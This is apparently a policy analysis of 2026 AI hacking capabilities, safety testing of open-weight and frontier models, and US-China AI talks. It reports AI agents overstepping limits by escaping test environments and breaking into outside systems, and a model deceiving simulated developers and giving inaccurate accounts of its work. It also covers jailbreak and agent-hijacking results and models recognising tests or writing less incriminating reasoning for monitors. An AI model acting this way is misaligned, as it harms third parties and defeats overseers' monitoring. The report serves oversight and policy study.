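| Open-weight model | Tester and field | Comparable closed model | Lag |
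|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields combined | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

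AISI summarises its results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. That range understates DeepSeek's lag. On The Last Ones, a simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not itself at the frontier of hacking, so V4 Pro must have been more than seven months behind. AISI gives its simulated networks less weight than the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks.

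The lag shows roughly how long defenders have to prepare, but it is hard to use as a forecast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open-weight models will catch up with these two as quickly as they did with earlier models.

GLM-5.2 was weakest at long attacks. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* suggests that a lack of persistence was at least part of the problem. GLM-5.2 solved none of the long scenarios in one of Irregular's test suites, although it often finished exploring the target or made an early break-in. OpenAI had found a similar weakness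 in gpt-oss a year earlier.

Further training seems to have helped a good deal. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and by its own measurements the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in two months. This is worrying because GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another organisation could in principle have trained them further in the same way, though it would have needed Z.ai's expertise, computing power and large collection of practice tasks. UK AISI made no special effort to improve the performance of the models it tested, so its results probably understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same weights.

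Even a weaker model can appeal to an attacker if it is cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs would help with a task that V4 Pro sometimes solves, but not with one where it gets stuck at the same step every time.

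### Kimi K3, a week after launch

UK AISI and CAISI tested one Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, before its weights were public. Moonshot launched the model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Moonshot still had a few days to reconsider publishing the weights, but neither institute could make it wait.

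Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, above GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never ran code of its own choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models, tested with their filters off, did so in an average of 20 of 41 tasks. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

However, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April, and Kimi K3, which was due for open release, followed about three months later, though much less reliably. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's true success rate is about 2% to 40%. If the true rate is 10%, ten independent attempts against a network without active defenders would have about a 65% chance of at least one success.

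The institutes called the assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability relied on ExploitBench alone. They compared K3 with American models they had tested much more broadly. A model that was weak at exploiting the browser flaws in ExploitBench but good at attacking networks would look less dangerous than it was.

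The assessment shows that government testers can produce useful results within a week of a launch, but also that they can't test much in that time. The published results cover only hacking. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, the institutes didn't train the model further to see what an attacker could turn it into.

### How well the safeguards held

CAISI's first detailed comparison of Chinese and American safeguards, in September 2025, found DeepSeek's to be much weaker. The report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In the simulation,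 the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details.

GLM-5.2 did much better on some of these tests in 2026. CAISI gave it 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking, and it refused most of them even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the publicly known attacks on agents made it act against its user. GLM-5.2 also resisted CAISI's automated search for new attacks better than the other open-weight models did, although the closed American models resisted it for longer.

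But when CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to develop exploits for ten software flaws, without stating a malicious purpose, it never refused. SaferAI, a French organisation that assesses AI risks, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the harmful tasks in its own evaluation. These results can be consistent with the refusals CAISI recorded, because a model trained to spot criminal intentions may refuse someone who says they want to rob a bank and still help someone who only asks for the technical work.

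Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, mainly those that involved reverse-engineering a program, but it complied when asked again. Refusals work poorly against hacking because security engineers make the same requests as attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

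GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The test therefore shows that GLM-5.2 is more willing than the American models to discuss dangerous biology, but not whether it is more useful to someone planning an attack.

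These comparisons also depend on how testers run the models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters, as someone who downloaded it might, and compared it with public versions of American models that had their filters on. It didn't test Z.ai's online service, which may behave differently. This was a sensible way to judge what each developer had released, but it can't show whether Z.ai's refusal training was worse than its American rivals', because the American models' scores also reflect their filters.

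The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* draws too broad a conclusion from CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2. The model was still several months behind the frontier, and it resisted some attacks well. CAISI also tested it with its refusals intact, so the results show only the least that a determined user could get from it. Even a perfect refusal score wouldn't have shown that the model was safe.

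### Fair tests and American competition policy

CAISI's reports on Chinese models do serve American competition policy, and the government has said so openly. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and assess the state of international competition. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed tracking competition with China and helping American AI win users abroad among CAISI's tasks. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

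That evaluation also covered more than safety. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, and it tracked how quickly people were downloading DeepSeek's models. This may matter to a business choosing a supplier, but it has little to do with whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

The measurements themselves hold up fairly well. UK AISI, which has no obvious reason to promote American companies, also found GLM-5.2 comparable with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking. Irregular tested a copy it ran itself and found GLM-5.2 in a similar range, though with lower reliability. CAISI has also published results that favoured Chinese developers, which it could have left out if it had wanted only to make Chinese models look bad. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on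 five of seven benchmarks, and in July it praised GLM-5.2's resistance to attacks on agents.

A more serious complaint is about which reports the public gets to read. CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, a month after officials told it to pause its public reports on models. The Associated Press wrote in November that public reporting had not resumed, but it may have been referring only to reports on American models, or only to the months after those two assessments were published.

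This imbalance has a partly innocent explanation. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and publish what they find, while CAISI gets unreleased American models through agreements with companies that have secrets to protect. CAISI's reports on China include American models only as a standard of comparison. Readers can learn in some detail where GLM-5.2's safeguards failed, but not what CAISI found when it tested Fable 5 before the government restricted it. A government that publishes reports mainly about its rivals can give a misleading picture even if the reports are accurate.

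### Evidence of actual misuse

There is much less evidence that anyone has used an open-weight model to do serious harm than that someone could. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. This may be a case of such harm, but Axios doesn't name the model the agents used. Open-source agents can run on a closed model, so the report doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights.

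Such cases are hard to document because a developer has no records of how people use private copies of its model. Investigators might recover the model from a seized computer or recognise its style in a piece of malware, but a careful attacker would leave little to find. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that misuse is rare.

The argument over GLM-5.3 was mostly about future harm. Three days after its launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills like GLM-5.3's would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so he had a commercial reason to say so, but the mechanism he described is plausible. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be overstated, citing Kimi K3's failure to run its own code in any ExploitBench task. That failure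 offers little reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored far higher than K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests.

The evidence that one open-weight model has helped defenders is firmer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts many open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on American frontier models kept them from helping. Z.ai also claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. That is the company's own count, and finding flaws improves security only if they are then fixed.

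## Would a review before release have caught the failures of 2026?

A review before release would have prevented few of the known failures of 2026. In the most serious ones, AI agents got into other organisations' systems while companies were still training or testing the agents, so the review would have come too late or never happened. In the last two cases in the table, testers found a problem before the model reached the public.

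| What happened | Was the model released? | Who found or disclosed it | Could a review before release have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, July | The main one was never meant for release; GPT-5.6 Sol came out on 9 July | Hugging Face | No |
| Claude models got into three organisations' systems | Some were, one wasn't | Anthropic | No, the test environment was at fault |
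| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems | Yes, on 9 July | Meta | Not the breach, but perhaps the release |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against outsiders during a UK AISI test | Yes | UK AISI | No, both were already out |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | No, it was experimental | Australia's prime minister confirmed it | No |
| An OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot, September | No | OpenAI's monitoring | No |
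| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its instructions in tests | No, OpenAI shelved it | OpenAI | OpenAI's own review did |
| GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks | Yes, on 3 September | UK AISI | No real harm occurred, but a regulator could have delayed the release |

### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

A review before release would not have covered the model that did most of the hacking of Hugging Face, because it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills internally, with some safeguards off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents broke into other systems while trying to solve the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

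Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and said on 21 July that its models were behind the attack.

OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to break out through an internal server because it couldn't finish its task without the internet. By 26 May, agents had succeeded, and an internal team saw some of this. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using the same server to pass messages, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July, after the agents had gained administrator control of it, and resumed testing on 7 July.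 The next day, agents got out again by another route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went through a government review of sorts before its public release on 9 July, two days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began. The review did not prevent Sol's part in the attack, and probably could not have, because the copies in OpenAI's test ran without the public version's safeguards and OpenAI would have kept testing even if the government had delayed the release.

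A review might have helped if it had entitled CAISI to see OpenAI's security incidents as well as its model. CAISI could then have learned of the 27 June alert two weeks before the attack. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not yet grasped the importance of the agents' messages, so they might not have thought the alert worth reporting.

### Misconfigured tests and slow disclosure

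In Anthropic's case, somebody had left a third-party test environment connected to the internet by mistake, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Claude models then got into the systems of three organisations. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the faulty tests went back to April.

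Meta's breach began in a similar way. MacCarthy writes that the testing company Irregular misconfigured an evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1, and the model reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it released the model. If the breach came before the launch, a reviewer who asked about incidents could have delayed the release until Meta understood what had gone wrong, but the other company's systems would already have been altered.

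Agents also acted against outsiders during government tests in July, when AISI was using seven models to compare an old simulated network with a new one. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports 19 documented actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of which OpenAI attributes to Sol. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, but had not told them explicitly how they could use it, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

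A government learns most about a model's abilities from tests run with its safeguards reduced, and in 2026 such tests themselves caused harm. Having a public body test every frontier model would probably lead to more incidents if the test environments were badly isolated.

The Medicare case is less well documented. Help Net Security reports that Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) describes the model involved as experimental. OpenAI had planned to give the agencies a full account once it finished investigating. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety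 Concerns* (2026).

At least one incident did not involve a break-in. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing, according to a New York Times report summarised by MeriTalk. The harm was small, but the submissions continued for as long as three months.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, because internal tests found that the model sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai reports that it was more deceptive than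 its predecessor.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better in one respect because it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. The Hugging Face agents had shown that persistence could lead agents to exceed their authority when a task seemed impossible.

This is the best example from 2026 of testing before release working as intended, because a company gave up a planned product although no law required it to. OpenAI had also acted on test results in August, when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, its top threshold for hacking ability. It then expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

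A company's own review is unreliable protection, though, because the company sets the standard and can change it. Competitors can also reach different conclusions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August, only days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were expected to go public, so a delay could be costly.

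Withholding a model from release also protects only the people who would have used it. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for the ones it ships to users. A model that falls below that bar could still run in OpenAI's research systems, where the Hugging Face attack started.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The public version has tighter restrictions, and users need separate verification for its hacking features, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. Outsiders can't tell from the model's success on Zero Energy whether OpenAI fixed the problem that had stopped GPT-6.1.

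### What OpenAI did with UK AISI's finding

UK AISI found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. AISI had built a new test from the summer's incidents to see whether the model would attack software projects that were not part of its task. AISI gave Astra a difficult hacking task on which earlier attempts had failed, in an environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, so no real system was at risk.

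In AISI results published on 28 September, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, although Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave it fewer tests. In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers. Astra often asked for permission first and got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

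OpenAI knew about the problem before the release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, reports an earlier AISI result in which the model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more explicitly, the model did so in only 2 of 500 runs. AISI was still running follow-up experiments at the time, which may explain why its later figure was higher.

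OpenAI published the finding and released the model the same day. It argued that Astra was better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring for misbehaviour whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools, and the public version has filters that were off during AISI's test.

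Both results can be right, because they came from very different situations. OpenAI's simulation is probably the better guide for most customers, who give a model ordinary work. AISI simulated a hacking test with the filters off and a faulty internet connection, the conditions in which agents attacked outsiders that summer. Its finding is therefore stronger evidence about the danger of testing Astra than of selling it.

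Even so, OpenAI's card was incomplete. It includes AISI's 60 out of 499 but no corresponding figure for Sol, so customers couldn't see that the new model did worse than the old one on this test until AISI told them 25 days after the launch.

A regulator with power over the release would have faced a difficult decision. All the attacks were simulated, clearer instructions prevented nearly all of them, and Astra often suspected that its surroundings weren't real. AISI couldn't tell how much that suspicion affected the model's behaviour. A regulator could reasonably have told OpenAI to wait until AISI had finished its follow-up experiments. The research organisation Apollo, which had only three days to test Astra for deception, warned that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were weak evidence because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

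### Oversight before release

Preventing the other failures in the table would have required oversight of what companies do with models before release. OpenAI now accepts part of this, and says in explaining its plans for Astra that it needs safeguards against unauthorised actions by the model during development as well as before deployment. It requires a model of Astra's class to pass tests of its behaviour before staff can use it, and then limits access for an initial period. Monitoring covers every run in which the model uses tools, and alerts people who can stop it.

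These measures resemble a release review held earlier, and there is some evidence that they help. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, whereas in July OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its agents were doing outside the company. But the run continued for about two and a half hours, and GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest complete attack on Zero Energy took just over five hours. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

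Monitoring may also become less reliable. It depends partly on reading the notes a model writes while it reasons, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in them. OpenAI also decides how well its monitoring must work. A public body would need access to a company's internal systems to check its monitoring, perhaps through outside evaluators stationed at the company.

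Containment rules would have addressed the Anthropic and Meta cases most directly. They could require developers, their contractors and government evaluators to prove that a test environment is cut off from the internet before running a model with reduced safeguards. Such a requirement would be much easier to enforce than a judgement about whether a model is safe, because an inspector can check a network connection.

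Clear instructions would also help, but they can't replace isolation. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked outsiders in 0.4% of runs when the limits were clearer. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in 1,000 independent runs is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. OpenAI has said that more than 1,000 agents were involved in the Hugging Face incident, so 1,000 is a realistic number of runs.

Mandatory incident reporting would not have stopped the first breach, but it might have prevented some of the later ones. Had OpenAI reported in May that agents were getting out through a shared server, other companies could have checked their own test environments. Hugging Face could also have learned sooner who was attacking it. Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is considering requiring such reports, and Clayton has cited Anthropic's visa applications as a reason to do so. But reporting works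 only if a company notices the incident and understands that it matters.

### Developers who publish little

The models in the table are all closed and come from companies that test heavily. A company that never runs hacking tests with the model's safeguards reduced will have no escapes from such tests to report, but it also won't know what its model can do. A company with weak monitoring may have had an escape without noticing. The table therefore can't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous than those of a developer with no disclosed incidents.

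Developers that disclose less are not necessarily hiding similar failures. In one relevant case, cited by MacCarthy, cybersecurity researchers reported that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 had also left its test environment, although it didn't break into anyone else's systems. This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to a few American companies. Any developer that trains an agent to keep trying when a task looks impossible has reason to expect some of the same behaviour.

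The cases also don't show that the lack of a public evaluator led to the release of a dangerous open-weight model, and there is little evidence that people have misused such models. But OpenAI justified releasing GPT-6 Astra partly by its filters and monitoring, which would not be available for an open-weight model. The safety of an open-weight model with the same result as Astra on AISI's test would have to depend on its training and each user's instructions.

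A review at release is therefore more useful for open weights than for the models in the table, because no one can correct a mistake after the weights are published. Meta said in the summer that it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a newer version of the model that had altered another company's systems. MacCarthy argues that Meta should be required to test the open version as rigorously as the closed one. The 2026 cases suggest that a reviewer should also ask what the model did while Meta was testing it.

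## How does the gap affect talks between Washington and Beijing?

People in the United States and China can download each other's open-weight models, so each country depends on the other's testing before publication. Neither requires much testing of open weights. China's filing rules probably don't cover a developer that only publishes weights, and the Trump administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary review, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A Chinese model can therefore reach American users before either government has tested it for dangerous capabilities.

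Closed models can also do harm abroad. Chinese testers can't examine an unreleased American model, but agents running on it could break into Chinese servers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, suspects that the Chinese Communist Party worries less about Chinese developers, which the Party thinks it can control, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors.

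### Why an agreement would need testers on both sides

Suppose the two governments agreed to block the release of any model that could break into a defended company network on its own. They would have to choose the network, the number of attempts and the token limit, and decide how often a model must succeed to count as dangerous. Each side would need somebody to run the test and convince the other side that the result was reported honestly. Each government would also need the power to stop a developer from releasing a model that crossed the threshold.

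Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution that can do all this, so even leaders who want an agreement may not get one that works. The agreement in the example would fail in the United States because Washington has no general power to stop a release, though CAISI could run the test. It would fail in China because the CAC, which could probably stop a release, has no such test.

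The officials who attend the talks can't make up for this gap. China's foreign ministry lacks the technical staff and the rank to direct the CAC, the industry ministry or the security services. The commerce ministry has more influence because of its role in export control, but higher-ranking bodies can step in on sensitive cases.

The argument applies only to promises that require somebody to measure what a model can do. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise needed no model testers because it set no threshold for a model's capabilities.

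### Why the Geneva talks lapsed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side. The Chinese foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania instead of its arms-control department. The two governments never held a second round, and both the channel and the State Department envoy post ended after Trump returned to office.

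Asia Society mainly blames the choice of delegates, who were generalists without technical knowledge of frontier models or authority over them. CAISI's history partly supports this, since it had testers and agreements with companies and survived the same change of president. But the new administration also had a more obvious use for CAISI, which could measure Chinese competition, than for Biden's channel to Beijing.

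The change of administration is a simpler explanation, because a new president brings in his own security staff. It can't be the whole reason either, since Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva without a second round. Mistrust could account for that delay, and Asia Society calls mistrust and competition fundamental. Its report cites official statements about who attended, but no participant who blames the staffing. The lack of expertise probably made the talks easier to drop, but one meeting is too little evidence to say that better-qualified delegates would have kept them going.

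### The talks of 2026

| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 May | Trump and Xi in Beijing | China announced a government dialogue |
| 20 September | Trade negotiators in New York | Agreement on a formal dialogue and an emergency line |
| 23–25 September | Xi's visit to Washington | The leaders endorsed both and promised another round by November |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | An unwritten understanding on military AI |

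Washington had still not issued its own statement about the dialogue when Asia Society published its analysis in July. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.

Trade negotiators led the New York talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who oversees finance and trade but not the CAC. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI discussion in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. Bessent gave more detail to CNBC, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. He hoped the two sides could agree on the main risks, and named runaway agents and hackers who don't work for any state.

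The governments described the September agreement in slightly different terms. The White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two sides had agreed to use that name for AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese release called it the China-US AI dialogue (Global Times, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026). More importantly, it wasn't clear which incidents were serious enough for the new channel or what each side would have to disclose.

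On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would bring pre-deployment evaluation into the talks. But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working. A week later, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

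Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen. Xi called for more coordination on AI's safety risks, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human must be involved before either country launches a major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the summit included this agreement.

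It is unclear whether officials also held the separate AI dialogue session due by November and, if they did, who attended and whether they exchanged any test methods. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the leaders' conversation may have replaced the session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

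### CAISI and CnAISDA

CAISI is a government centre that tests models, while its nominal Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network that does not test models itself. If CAISI proposed a common test, CnAISDA would have to pass it to a member such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory could probably run the test, but neither it nor CAISI could promise that its government would act on the result. Asia Society hopes the talks will push China to concentrate its testing in a few members of the network and give them more power.

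CAISI is also an awkward partner for Beijing because its reports on Chinese models serve American competition policy. Asia Society says American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended. The intelligence agencies know more about hacking, but each country's agencies are the ones the other most suspects of breaking into its networks. Asia Society doubts that the NSA belongs in the first rounds of talks.

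Joint testing of a closed model would be even harder. A rival's testers could use the version with reduced refusals to hack, or use its answers to train their own model, which is called distillation. Chinese researchers argue, correctly, that they can't assess a system without access to it, but officials in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology. The White House publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Beijing is suspicious too, because American developers work so closely with their government that they can look like part of its security apparatus.

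The NSA's threshold for hacking ability is classified, so American negotiators can't tell their Chinese counterparts which models count as dangerous. They would need a second threshold that they could share. Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post demanding that Washington first prove that its rules bind its own companies. Many analysts read the post as a statement of China's conditions. Washington can't easily meet that demand because the wider American framework is secret too.

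US export restrictions also hinder cooperation. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the CnAISDA members that test models, is on the Entity List, which CAISI's parent department uses to restrict exports to foreign organisations. CAISI's staff could still talk to the academy's researchers, but they would need a licence to send them controlled American software for a test.

Asia Society thinks talks might start more easily with biological and nuclear risks than with hacking, because neither government wants such weapons to spread. Washington accuses Chinese hackers of targeting American infrastructure, so a conversation about hacking tests could quickly become one about spying. But the American tests of AI models for nuclear risks are top secret, so even there the two sides could probably share only general methods and conclusions.

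### What they could exchange without sharing models

The two countries could use the same test without handing over closed models. Each would run it on its own models and report the results, which the other would have to trust. They could first check their methods on an open-weight model that both can download. For example, each side might give that model 100 attempts at a hacking task, with one counting 50 successes and the other 30. If the two tests were the same, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 comparisons, so the testers would know to look for a difference in the tools, token limits or instructions they had used.

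Such a comparison would not reveal secret weights, and the testers could use a task that was already public. It would carry some risk, because a method for drawing out a model's best performance can also help an attacker or a competitor. But NIST already publishes draft guidance on testing, so a useful exchange could start with published methods and the practical problems of applying them.

Washington and Beijing could also try to agree on how to define the risks, and Asia Society suggests using China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as a reference. The CCTV post called for distinguishing a "genuine security threat" from technological competition. The Center for American Progress would start with that distinction, using a narrow definition that the two sides could widen later. The two sides may still disagree while using the same words, since Chinese officials and researchers use "loss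 of control" in several senses.

Incident notices don't require access to the other side's models either. If an escaped American agent attacked a Chinese power company, a prompt message that the attack came from a company's test could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US government. But Washington would first have to know the source of the attack. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI did not announce that its models were responsible until ten days after the intrusion began. Had the target been Chinese, US officials would have depended on OpenAI for an explanation, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe it.

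The Center for American Progress proposes that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face incident and take technical questions. The Chinese officials would probably learn more from this than from a promise to report incidents. The American delegation would need to include someone who understood what the agents had done.

### Rivalry

Sceptics think better institutions would change little because the two countries are competing over the technology itself. After the May summit, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* described the new trade and investment boards as "a management device" that left AI and advanced chips "outside the room". The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) likewise concluded that strategic competition was unchanged.

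AI has since entered the talks, but the events of November mostly support the sceptics. When Bessent and Greer spoke to He on 6 November, the Chinese side complained about new American economic restrictions. Xinhua's account of the call, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), doesn't mention AI. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

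Officials also doubt that the other side would slow down. "We can't pause," Bessent said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause". After Shenzhen, he called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). A government that thinks this way is unlikely to delay its own companies' models because of a foreign test, even if the testers are very good.

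The Center for American Progress argues that the two sides need a common interest, not trust, and that both would suffer if a model escaped control. This is a good reason to exchange warnings but a weaker reason to limit releases, because a country that delays a model is immediately at a disadvantage and can't be sure its rival will also delay. Rivalry is therefore probably the main obstacle to a binding agreement.

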